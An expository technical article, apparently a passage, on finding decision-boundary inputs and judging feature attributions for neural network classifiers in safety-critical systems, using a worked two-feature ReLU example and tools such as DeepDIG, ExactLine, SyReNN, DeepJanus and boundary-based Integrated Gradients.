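# Explaining Neural Network Decisions at Boundary Values and Corner Cases in Safety-Critical Systems

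## Boundary values, corner cases and explanations

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and assigns it one class from a fixed list, for example pedestrian or cyclist, or tumour or healthy tissue. Its designers fit the network's weights, often millions of numbers, to labelled examples instead of writing the classification rule themselves. Manufacturers build these classifiers into safety-critical systems such as cars, aircraft and medical devices, whose failure can kill people or do serious damage.

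Engineers doubt a classifier most near its decision boundary and on rare inputs that its training examples hardly cover. In both cases, they look for an explanation of why the network assigned a particular class to the input. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and concluded that industry had a "crucial need" for more interpretable networks. They also point to ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which requires manufacturers to produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system, including any neural network in it, is acceptably safe for a stated use.

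### Boundary-value analysis in ordinary software

The practice of examining boundaries closely comes from software testing. Testers cannot run a program on every possible input, so they group inputs that the program should treat alike and test the values at the edges of each group, a method called boundary-value analysis. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, give the example of a registration form that accepts login names of 6 to 15 characters. Lengths 0 to 5 are too short and lengths of 16 or more are too long, so the tester tries names of length 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16. A stricter version also tests the neighbours of each edge value, for a total of ten lengths.

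These few tests catch many faults because the usual fault is a misplaced boundary, where the programmer typed "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Hamburg and Roman list ten wrong ways of coding the lower limit. Testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight of them. Adding lengths 4 and 7 exposes the other two, which check for a length of exactly 5 and for any length other than 6.

*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) defines boundary testing as checking whether the expected boundary, which comes from the specification, coincides with the actual boundary, which comes from the running program. When they differ, the program may be at fault, or the tester's idea of the expected boundary may need correcting. Actual boundaries can surprise people even in well-tested code. Dobslaw and colleagues tried the day after the largest date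 that the Julia programming language officially supports, and the library accepted it as valid. When they raised the year instead, the library returned a date on the 28th, although they had entered the 31st, and gave no error message.

### A threshold in the requirements, a boundary in the weights

Boundary-value analysis needs ordered inputs, so that everything between two members of a class also belongs to the class. Hamburg and Roman warn that the basic technique is not easily applied when several variables act together, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 variables. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) contrast such inputs with those of a function that adds two integers, where five well-chosen values for each integer give 25 combinations that cover the edges. Nobody can write down the corresponding values for photographs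 of pedestrians, because the input space is almost unconstrained and its division into classes is unclear.

Some of this difficulty also exists in conventional software. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022), which automates the technique for conventional programs, notes that the field has no clear and objective method for identifying the partitions or the boundaries between them. But in a conventional program, somebody wrote the comparison that sets the boundary, and a colleague can read it in the source code.

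A neural network's specified threshold is the value at which the class should change under the requirements or the labelling rule. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) studies a driver-monitoring network for which the label "top centre" starts at a gaze angle of 67.5 degrees. The learned decision boundary is where the trained network's output actually changes. It is a by-product of fitting the weights, so nobody wrote it down, and nobody can find it by reading the weights one by one. The threshold is an angle, but the network receives pixels, so a tester who wants to check an angle just to one side of 67.5 degrees first needs a way to produce an image of an eye at that angle.

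### Scores, margins and regions

The network computes a score f_i(x) for each class i from the input x and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. A larger margin means a clearer decision, and a margin of zero means the top two classes tie.

The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs x where their scores tie, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write this as F_ij(x) = 0, where F_ij = f_i − f_j. With three or more classes, the tied scores must also be the highest, since a tie between lower scores does not affect the decision. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) states this condition explicitly.

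The gap between a network's output scores is easy to confuse with an input's distance from the decision boundary, partly because "margin" is used for both. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "margin" for the distance and "logit margin" for the gap between logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines the distance in input space as the smallest displacement of the input that produces a tie between scores. An input can have a large logit margin and still be close to the boundary if the scores change quickly as the input moves toward it.

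How the scores change depends on the network's building blocks. The easiest networks to analyse use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a number z into max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, every score is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. As *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out, these patterns divide the input space into a finite number of convex polytopes (flat-sided cells without dents), and the network is linear in this sense within each cell. The decision boundary is therefore made of flat pieces and may bend where it crosses from one cell into the next.

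In principle one could list the cells and solve for the boundary in each, but there can be too many of them. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives an upper bound of 2^n regions for n hidden neurons, or about 10^30 for a hundred neurons. Actual counts can be far lower, and they depend on the definition of a "linear region", which *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) found to vary across publications. The exhaustive approach is still impractical, and Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, judge that it takes too much computation for any modern network.

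### A network with two features

A very small network makes the definitions concrete. It has two input features, x1 and x2, two classes, A and B, and one ReLU neuron, which computes max(0, x2 − 1). Class A always scores 2. Class B scores x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 1). As long as A is ahead, the margin is

F = 2 − x1 − 3·max(0, x2 − 1).

A positive F means class A and a negative F means class B. For the input x = (0.5, 0.9), the neuron is off because 0.9 is below 1, so F = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the decision is A.

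The boundary has two pieces, one for each state of the neuron:

- Where x2 is at most 1, the neuron is off and F = 2 − x1. This is zero on the vertical line x1 = 2.
- Where x2 is above 1, the neuron is on and F = 2 − x1 − 3·(x2 − 1) = 5 − x1 − 3·x2. This is zero on the sloping line x1 + 3·x2 = 5.

The pieces meet at (2, 1), where the boundary bends.

We find the boundary point nearest to (0.5, 0.9) by comparing the distances to each piece of the boundary. The vertical piece is 1.5 away, at (2, 0.9). The distance to the line containing the sloping piece is |0.5 + 3·0.9 − 5| / √(1² + 3²) = 1.8 / 3.16 = 0.57. The shortest path to that line is perpendicular to it, in the direction (1, 3), and ends at (0.5 + 0.18, 0.9 + 0.54) = (0.68, 1.44). Because x2 is above 1 there, the point lies on the real boundary and not on an extension of the line into the cell where the neuron is off. It is therefore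 the nearest boundary point.

Most of that shortest path is a change in x2, but at the input itself x2 has no effect on either score because the neuron is off.

The same network shows why testing on both sides of a threshold is harder here than for login names. Suppose the requirements put the change from A to B at x1 = 2 for every x2. A tester who fixes x2 at 0.5 and tries x1 = 1.9 and x1 = 2.1 gets A and B, as required, and may well conclude that the boundary is in the right place. But the learned boundary bends at higher values of x2, and at x2 = 1.3 it lies at x1 = 1.1. The input (1.5, 1.3) should be A, but the network returns B because F = 2 − 1.5 − 0.9 = −0.4.

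In real image classifiers, almost every image lies close to the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and searched around each for perpendicular directions in which the boundary was nearest. For a network with ordinary training, the change needed to reach the boundary was too slight to notice in roughly the first fifty directions. Even a clear photograph of a horse is that close, so a short distance in pixels does not mean that a driver or a doctor would find an image ambiguous. A tester who wants images that really are ambiguous, such as an eye at 67 degrees, needs another criterion besides small distance.

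### Corner cases

The term "corner case" has at least two meanings. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, reports that some authors use it for any input on which the system behaves wrongly, while others reserve it for rare combinations of input values. The survey adopts the first meaning. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes corner cases as data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation, and that are scarce in datasets or missing from them.

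Rarity is the more useful criterion for planning tests. If corner cases are defined by wrong behaviour, nobody can recognise one until the network has failed on it. Under the rarity definition, a corner case is a rare input or combination of conditions that the training data hardly cover. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) formally define a corner case as an input with its correct label whose probability under the training data is approximately zero. They distinguish an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar scene from a familiar scene under a change that affects the whole image, such as fog.

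Under their definition, whether something is a corner case depends on the dataset. Fog is no longer a corner case once the training set contains enough foggy images. Lists of difficult scenarios based on human intuition don't account for this. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of one such list that classifies traffic jams as anomalies, although the cars BMW and Daimler sell with conditional self-driving drive themselves only in traffic jams.

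By definition, a corner case need not lie near a decision boundary. In the two-feature network, the input (−10, 0) gets class A with a margin of 12, eight times the margin at (0.5, 0.9). If every training example had x1 between 0 and 4, no training data would support that large margin, and A could be the wrong answer. Real networks can also produce large margins far from their training data, so a search for small margins will miss many corner cases. A search for rare inputs can instead miss inputs near a boundary, such as the eye at 67 degrees if the training set has many eyes at about that angle.

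### Kinds of explanation

Engineers use several kinds of explanation at boundary values and corner cases. A feature attribution scores each input feature by its importance to the decision. Drawn as an image, it is called a heatmap, a term also used for such scores on the neurons of an inner layer. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that receives a different decision ("if only this had been different"). A semifactual explanation is a change that leaves the decision the same ("even if this had been different"). A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose fixed values guarantee the decision while all other features vary within a stated range.

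An explanation can be well made and still mislead. In the literature, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, as opposed to how plausible it looks to a person. For example, a heatmap that highlights the pupil in a picture of an eye looks plausible, but a person can't tell from looking at it whether the pupil drove the network's decision.

### What engineers look for

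An inconsistency is a mismatch between the network's behaviour and its specification, between its decisions on inputs it should treat alike, or between a decision and the relevant evidence. Engineers look for four kinds in particular.

1. The learned boundary lies off the specified threshold. If a gaze classifier switches at 70 degrees where the labelling rule has 67.5, it gets every image in between wrong. Overall accuracy may hardly register this, since few test images need fall in a gap of 2.5 degrees.

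2. Near-identical inputs receive different decisions. Wang and colleagues cite cases in which seemingly minor changes to the lighting or orientation of an image led to drastic errors. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts every changed prediction on a slightly altered input as a failure, but labels it a violation of decision stability and not of correctness. The caution is sensible. Two eyes at 67 and 68 degrees look nearly the same, and the labelling rule puts them in different classes.

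3. The decision is right and the reason is irrelevant. Dobslaw and colleagues note that testers of ordinary software already know this problem as accidental correctness. For a network, Fahmy and colleagues describe a classifier that labels most female doctors as nurses because of a gender imbalance in its training set, a fault that shows up as errors on doctors with long hair. If that classifier relies on hair length, it also labels a long-haired nurse correctly, and an accuracy test records a success. Of the four kinds, this one gives the strongest motive for explanations, since the output alone contains no sign of a fault.

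4. The specification lacks a class that the world contains. The gaze detector of Fahmy and colleagues had eight directions to choose from and none for an eye looking at the middle centre. For such an eye every available answer is wrong, however well the network has learned its boundaries, and the repair starts with the list of classes.

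## How inputs on a decision boundary are found

To explain a decision at the boundary, an engineer needs an input on the boundary. Test sets rarely contain one, because a network almost never gives two classes exactly equal scores for a photograph. Engineers therefore construct boundary inputs, most simply by bisection. They take two inputs that the network puts in different classes, evaluate the network halfway between them, keep the half whose endpoints are in different classes, and repeat.

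The two-feature network assigns class A to (1, 1.3) and class B to (1.5, 1.3). The midpoint, at x1 = 1.25, gets B, so there is a boundary point between 1 and 1.25. The next midpoint, 1.125, also gets B, and the one after that, 1.0625, gets A. After ten steps, the interval containing the true value of 1.1 is less than 0.0005 wide.

Bisection has two problems when the inputs are images. The midpoint between a photograph of a car and a photograph of a bird looks like a double exposure, which no camera would produce in normal use. The network may also assign that midpoint to a third class, such as frog, and then either half of the line between the photographs may not contain a tie between car and bird.

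### Realistic ties between two classes

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) address both problems in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* with a method called DeepDIG. They require a boundary input, which they call a borderline instance, to resemble real data and to receive almost equal probabilities from the network for the two classes.

DeepDIG first moves images of a class s just across the boundary into a class t. For this it trains an autoencoder, a network A that compresses an image x and reconstructs it, to minimise the sum over all images of

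‖x − A(x)‖² + α · CE(f(A(x)), t).

The first term is the squared pixel difference between the image and its reconstruction. The second, the cross-entropy, is small when the classifier f gives the reconstruction a high probability of being class t. Karimi and colleagues set the weight α, which balances the two terms, to 0.8. The output still looks like an image of class s, but the classifier puts it in class t.

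A second autoencoder turns these outputs into images that the classifier assigns to s again. This gives two very similar images on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG bisects between them until the two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001, and discards the pair if the classifier assigns a midpoint to a third class.

The images from the first autoencoder are adversarial examples: slightly altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong although a person would still recognise them. Earlier studies had used adversarial examples as samples of the boundary. Karimi and colleagues agree that these examples lie close to the boundary but deny that they are borderline instances. An attack succeeds once the wrong class has the highest score by any margin, whereas a borderline instance requires a tie. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, but it means that an explanation of an adversarial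 example accounts for a wrong decision, which may have a large margin, rather than for a tie.

To see what the autoencoders contribute, Karimi and colleagues also ran bisection on pairs of training images, choosing them either at random or by closeness in an inner layer of the network. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each method found a tie. The MNIST networks had to distinguish handwritten ones from twos, and the CIFAR-10 networks had to distinguish cars from birds.

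| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Closest pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.66 | 79.33 | 86.48 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.19 | 48.48 | 22.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.60 | 12.06 | 13.62 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 73.65 | 13.96 | 38.47 |

When they succeed, all three methods bring the two probabilities very close together, but the images they produce look different. On a dataset of clothing, bisection between training images produced trousers superimposed on a pullover. DeepDIG's cars and birds lost their colours but stayed recognisable. The evidence that they look realistic is weak, though, because it rests on the researchers' own visual inspection.

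### Every change of decision on a line

Bisection finds one change of decision between two inputs. If the decision changes three times between them, bisection does not detect the other two changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that finds all the changes along the line between the inputs.

ExactLine uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Along a straight line of inputs, the number going into a first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate, from q at the start to r at the end. If q and r have opposite signs, the neuron switches at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the line at every such point and passes each piece on to the next layer as a new straight line. After the last layer, every class score is linear on each piece, so the scores at the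 two ends of a piece determine all the scores between them and every point where the leading class changes.

On the line from (1.5, 0) to (1.5, 2) in the two-feature network, the neuron's input, x2 − 1, goes from −1 to 1, so the neuron switches halfway, at (1.5, 1). F stays at 0.5 up to that point, then falls linearly to −2.5, reaching zero one sixth of the way along the second half, at x2 = 1.17. This calculation shows, without sampling, that the decision changes nowhere else on the line.

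For a network with l ReLU layers of d neurons each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to d^l. For a fixed number of layers, this is polynomial in the width, whereas precise methods that cover the whole input space take exponential time. In practice, most neurons never switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

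### Maps of an aircraft-avoidance network

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ExactLine on a network for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network has five inputs: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading relative to one's own aircraft, and the speeds of both. It chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

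In one head-on encounter where only the distance to the intruder varied, ExactLine showed a stretch of "strong left" within a stretch of "weak left". A plot made from a finite set of samples along the same line did not show it. Sampling can miss any region narrower than the gap between samples, and the results don't reveal that the region exists. A denser grid would have caught this one, but the tester doesn't know in advance how dense the grid needs to be.

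A later tool, *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), extends the computation from lines to planes. It starts with a polygon of inputs and cuts it wherever a neuron switches, layer by layer, until the network is linear on every piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped eight encounters this way, each with a fixed relative heading and fixed speeds, so that only the intruder's position varied. Each map had between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces and took 10 to 13 seconds to compute.

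These counts also show how coarse sampling can be. The slow head-on map has 33,200 pieces, so a grid of 100 by 100 points would leave more than two thirds of them without a point. Because most pieces contain no change of decision, the grid would still show the overall pattern of decisions correctly, but it would miss the small regions.

For comparison, Sotoudeh and Thakur used DeepPoly, a tool that computes guaranteed but loose bounds on a network's outputs. When they divided the plane into a 25 by 25 grid, DeepPoly could not determine the advisory in most of the interesting region. With a 100 by 100 grid, it took 128 to 153 seconds per map and still approximated the boundaries imprecisely.

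The exact maps contain several inconsistencies. The most alarming is a band behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can trigger "weak left", which turns the aircraft towards the intruder. Pockets of strong advice also appear inside regions of weak advice. These turn the aircraft in the same direction as the surrounding advice, so their harm depends on how an unnecessarily hard turn affects the encounter. Finally, the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" is asymmetrical, even though the situation is symmetrical.

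Sotoudeh and Thakur changed the network's weights to remove the pockets and the band and to enforce the symmetry. Such a repair can be checked using the map. If the same class leads at every corner of a piece, it leads everywhere inside that piece, so checking a finite number of corners covers infinitely many positions. Because SyReNN uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest confirming the results at higher precision where exactness matters.

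A bigger limitation is that each map varies only two inputs and fixes the other three. A pocket that appears only at some intermediate speed is missing from all eight maps. Sotoudeh and Thakur experimented with more dimensions, but keeping track of the faces of the pieces took too much computation. The limitation is more severe for images, because a plane through a space of 3,072 dimensions contains almost none of the images a camera might take.

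In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use ACAS Xu as a benchmark, but they cover all the inputs at once and give up exactness. They draw random inputs and tend to discard those whose outputs are far from the boundary between satisfying and violating a stated safety condition. A decision tree fitted to the remaining samples divides the input space into boxes, and a verification tool classifies each box as safe, unsafe or undecided. The procedure then repeatedly subdivides the most probable undecided box until the undecided boxes, which must contain the safety boundary, have a total probability below a chosen threshold.

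Their sampling uses closeness in the output to judge closeness in the input, which is unreliable where scores change quickly. Poorly chosen samples make the boxes less efficient but do not invalidate the result, because the verification tool checks each box independently.

### Pairs on either side of a failure

Software testers usually care more about the points where a system starts to fail than about ties. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) calls the set of these points the frontier of behaviours. The paper's tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and the other incorrectly.

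DeepJanus does not alter pixels directly. For handwritten digits, it converts the image into smooth curves and moves their control points, so the result still looks like a pen stroke. For a simulated self-driving car, it moves the control points that define the shape of a road. An evolutionary search keeps and mutates the most promising pairs according to two measures:

- The first rewards pairs that differ from the pairs already found and whose two members are close to each other. Without the reward for novelty, the search got stuck in a small part of the frontier.
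- The second drives a pair towards the frontier. For a classifier, each member gets the confidence in the correct class minus the highest confidence in any other class. The search minimises the product of these two numbers, and a pair reaches the goal when one number is positive and the other negative.

Riccio and Tonella compared a digit classifier with 99.11% test accuracy and a deliberately badly trained one with 84.34%. They expected the good classifier to fail only on digits that people also find hard to read. They showed people 90 misclassified images from each frontier, with one person judging each image. People still recognised the original digit in 69 of the 90 images from the good classifier's frontier. The bad classifier's frontier contained even more readable digits, as expected, but the good classifier evidently also has decision boundaries near legible digits.

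The driving results were more reassuring. A pair of roads was on the frontier if the car stayed in its lane on one and left it on the other. Riccio and Tonella checked the failing roads against American highway guidelines, which require a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. Almost all the roads the well-trained car failed on were too tightly curved to meet them. A car trained only on one wavy road also failed on many valid roads. The guidelines are a firmer test of validity than a single reader's judgement, but there is no equivalent for photographs of pedestrians.

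DeepJanus needs an editable model of the input, such as the curves of a digit, and nobody has one for varied photographs. Mimicry, a tool by Weißl and colleagues, instead uses a StyleGAN, an image generator trained on the same data as the classifier. The generator builds an image from a stack of number lists, where the first lists control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour. Mimicry generates an image, finds the classifier's second most probable class for it, and generates a target image of that class. It then mixes the two stacks and searches for the weights that make the classifier's probabilities for the two classes as close to equal as possible. Each list has its own weight, so Mimicry can give a blue car the shape of a truck while keeping it blue.

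Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on five datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. It got closer to the boundary than DeepJanus and Sinvad, a tool that perturbs a generator's input with random noise. Human judges also rated more of its images as valid, and its lead grew with the complexity of the dataset. A follow-up, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), uses Mimicry to study truncation, a setting that keeps a generator close to its typical output. Truncation matters because a boundary image may have to be slightly untypical. A generator can only produce what it has learned from its training data, so rare conditions missing from the data are likely to be missing from the tests.

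A small change to an input can change its correct label at a specified threshold, such as the gaze angle of 67.5 degrees, but these tools assume that it does not.

### Many boundary points around every image

The methods described so far find a boundary point near an input, though not necessarily the nearest one. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues on CIFAR-10 networks suggest that the decision can change at more than one place around an input, although explanations often treat the nearest boundary point as the only one.

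For each image, Paiton and colleagues found the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, then the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and sublinearly over these directions, with most of the increase in the first few, so the nearest boundary point was not much closer to the image than the others.

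With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of length 0.25 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In their tests, a change of this length cut the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network from 95% to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth. At length 0.5, accuracy was zero along each of the first ten directions.

The boundary might still have been farther away between these directions, so Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random mixtures of them for each image and used bisection to look for the boundary along each one. The boundary was usually close there as well. They could measure its distance only where it lay within the valid pixel range, as it did for at least 40% of the mixtures in the ordinarily trained network and 60% in an adversarially trained one.

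Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, moved the boundary further away. A change of length 0.5 along the first direction lowered this network's accuracy from 91% to 65%. People could see the changes from about the twentieth direction instead of the fiftieth. The boundaries were also flatter. To measure how sharply they bend, Paiton and colleagues had to replace the ReLU with a smooth function, because a ReLU boundary is flat except at its creases. Their curvature results therefore describe smooth networks closely related to ReLU networks. Flatter boundaries are useful for explanations because a straight-line approximation at one boundary point stays accurate over a larger area.

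Different directions can also lead to different classes. Around an image of a deer, some of the fifty boundary points may border on horse and others on frog. With adversarial training, the mix of neighbouring classes became more even for eight of the ten classes in the smaller of two networks, and for six of ten in the larger. A small change of direction can therefore change which class an explanation contrasts with deer.

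Which boundary point is nearest depends on how distance is measured. From (0.5, 0.9) in the two-feature network, the nearest boundary point in straight-line distance is (0.68, 1.44). If distance means the largest change to any single feature, the nearest point is (0.95, 1.35), which changes both features by 0.45. If it means the sum of the changes, the nearest point is (0.5, 1.5), which changes only x2. An engineer who uses the nearest point to judge which feature mattered would therefore conclude "mostly x2", "both equally" or "only x2", depending on the measure.

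In *zoNNscan*, Jaouen and Le Merrer (2018) use entropy rather than distance to pick out the doubtful images in a test set. They draw 10,000 random inputs from a small cube around an image and average the entropy of the network's probabilities, scaled so that 0 means complete confidence in one class and 1 means equal probabilities for all. They tested this score on the 182 MNIST images on which three networks disagreed. For one network, these images averaged 0.69, compared with 0.37 for ordinary test images. For another, the averages were 0.30 and 0.24. The two groups' scores overlapped in every network, so the score can rank images for inspection but cannot reliably separate doubtful images from ordinary ones.

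### The cost of finding the nearest point

Paiton and colleagues say that solving their search exactly is infeasible for deep networks, so they use a numerical optimiser instead. A fast general method is unlikely to exist, because finding the nearest boundary point of a ReLU network is NP-hard. A fast method for this problem would also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

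One of these problems is satisfiability. It consists of n true-or-false variables and m clauses such as "p or not q or r", and asks whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. To turn it into a boundary search, build a network with one input x_i per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Class A always scores n + m. Class B scores

Σ |2x_i − 1| + Σ (1 − max(0, 1 − s_j)).

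The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. For each clause j, s_j is the sum of x_i for every plain variable and 1 − x_i for every negated one. ReLU neurons can compute all of this, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

At the point where every input is 1/2, the first sum is zero and the second is at most m, so the point is in class A. Within a straight-line distance of √n/2 from this point, the first sum is at most n, and it reaches n only where every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum reaches m at such a point only if every clause is true. Class B can therefore tie with class A within this distance only at an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. The nearest boundary point is exactly √n/2 away if such an assignment exists, and further away otherwise, so a method that always found the nearest boundary point quickly could also solve satisfiability quickly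 by checking whether the distance is √n/2.

The result concerns the worst case, and for small networks the exact distance from an input to the boundary can often be computed. For large networks, a search such as Paiton and colleagues' gives only an upper bound on this distance, because there may be a boundary point closer than the one it finds. Proving a lower bound, a radius within which the decision never changes, requires formal verification.

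## What feature attributions show near a boundary

Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and LIME, three widely used feature attribution methods, can rank the features differently near a decision boundary.

Each method explains a single number the network computes, often the score of the chosen class. In the two-feature network, class A scores 2 for every input, so explaining that score would give both features zero whenever the network chooses A. The calculations below instead explain the margin F, which depends on the scores of both classes.

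### Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and LIME

A saliency map is the gradient of the explained number with respect to the input:

S(x) = ∂F/∂x.

Each entry in the saliency map is the rate at which F changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. At (0.5, 0.9), the neuron is off and F = 2 − x1, so the map is (−1, 0).

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline b, for example an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

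IG_i(x; b) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. With b = (0, 0), the neuron is off along the whole line, so the attribution is (−0.5, 0). Its sum, −0.5, is the margin at the input (1.5) minus the margin at the baseline (2).

LIME, short for locally interpretable model-agnostic explanations, doesn't need gradients. It draws random samples z around the input, runs the network on them, and fits a linear function w·z + c by minimising

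Σ π(z) · (F(z) − w·z − c)².

The weight π(z) is larger for samples close to x. LIME usually also limits the number of nonzero entries in w to keep the explanation short. The entries of w are the attribution.

Both the saliency map and Integrated Gradients give x2 a score of zero at (0.5, 0.9). Yet the input reaches the boundary if x2 rises by 0.6, whereas x1 alone would have to rise by 1.5.

### How a gradient misses the nearest boundary

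The problem does not arise in linear classifiers, as Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, and its gradient is the same everywhere and perpendicular to that boundary. The gradient therefore gives the boundary's orientation correctly, however far the input is from it.

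In a ReLU network, the gradient describes only the linear region that contains the input. At (0.5, 0.9), the gradient is perpendicular to the vertical piece of the decision boundary, which is 1.5 away, even though the sloping piece is only 0.57 away.

The gradient can also lead to a boundary that doesn't exist. At (3, 1.05), the neuron is on and the decision is B. Extending the local linear function from there puts the boundary 0.36 away, at about (2.89, 0.71), but at that point the neuron is off and the decision is still B. The nearest real boundary point is the corner at (2, 1), 1.00 away. Wang and colleagues think such misses are common because adversarial attacks that recompute the gradient after every small step usually beat an attack that follows only the first gradient.

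An input exactly on the boundary is easier to explain than one a short distance off it, as nearly every photograph in a test set is. At (0.68, 1.44) the gradient is (−1, −3), perpendicular to the sloping piece of the boundary. A saliency map of the margin is therefore a good choice for the ties that engineers construct by bisection, except on a crease such as (2, 1), where the gradient jumps.

The attribution (−1, 0) is correct in the sense that a tiny change in x2 has no effect on the output, and for some purposes that is what the engineer wants to know. Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classification should identify the features that the network uses to place the input on its side of the boundary. An engineer checking a specified threshold wants to know which features those are, and using the local gradient to find them can give the wrong result.

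### Attributions measured from the boundary

Wang and colleagues propose two attributions that start from x′, the nearest boundary point. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at x′ instead of at x. In the example it is (−1, −3), so x2 now counts three times as much as x1. They define the map with the score of the chosen class. Unlike the gradient of the margin, the gradient of a single score need not be perpendicular to the surface where two scores tie.

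Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, or BIG, uses x′ as the baseline. For the example, the path runs from (0.68, 1.44) to (0.5, 0.9):

- x1 falls by 0.18. Its gradient is −1 all the way, so it scores 0.18.
- x2 falls by 0.54. The neuron is on for the first 0.44, where the gradient is −3, and off for the remaining 0.1, where the gradient is zero. So x2 scores 3 · 0.44 = 1.32.

The attribution is (0.18, 1.32). It sums to 1.5, the whole margin, because F is zero at the baseline.

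The result still depends on how the engineer measures distance. If distance is the largest change to any single feature, the nearest boundary point is (0.95, 1.35) and BIG gives (0.45, 1.05). If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest point is (0.5, 1.5) and BIG gives (0, 1.5). Both attributions also sum to 1.5, so the engineer can't use completeness to choose between them.

BIG does remove another arbitrary choice, that of the baseline. Ordinary Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by x_i − b_i, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, however much the network relies on it. In the two-feature network, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) changes the attribution from (−0.5, 0) to (−0.5, 3). Wang and colleagues show the same effect on a picture of a white dog and a black dog that a network labelled "Labrador retriever". With a black baseline, Integrated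 Gradients attributed the label to the white dog's body. BIG attributed it to the black dog, and a follow-up experiment that masked parts of the picture supported BIG. This is a single picture, but the multiplication by x_i − b_i applies to every image.

A related method, Adversarial Gradient Integration, also starts at an adversarial example but follows the winding path that the attack took. Wang and colleagues object that such a path can treat identical features differently. For the function min(x, y), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path that raises x first and then y gives all the credit to y, although swapping the two features does not change the output. A straight path gives them equal credit.

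All these methods depend on a good search for x′. Finding the nearest point exactly is NP-hard, so Wang and colleagues ran three adversarial attacks and kept the closest result. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the first attack alone found points at an average distance of 0.412, and adding a second cut this to 0.120. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, the search changed the decision for only 72.1% of the images. For the rest, their program used the last point the first attack visited, which had not crossed the boundary. A poor search can undo the benefit of the method. In the two-feature network, for example, a search that ended at (2, 0.9) would give (1.5, 0), and x2 would again look irrelevant.

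### When the gradient is close enough

An ordinary saliency map is much cheaper than a boundary search, so it helps to know when the two agree. Wang and colleagues give a condition. Suppose that near x the gradient changes at a limited rate λ, so that for every input z within a distance δ of x,

‖S(z) − S(x)‖ ≤ λ‖z − x‖.

Let x′ be the nearest boundary point, no further than δ away, and let n be the gradient there, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Their Proposition 1 states that

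‖n − S(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

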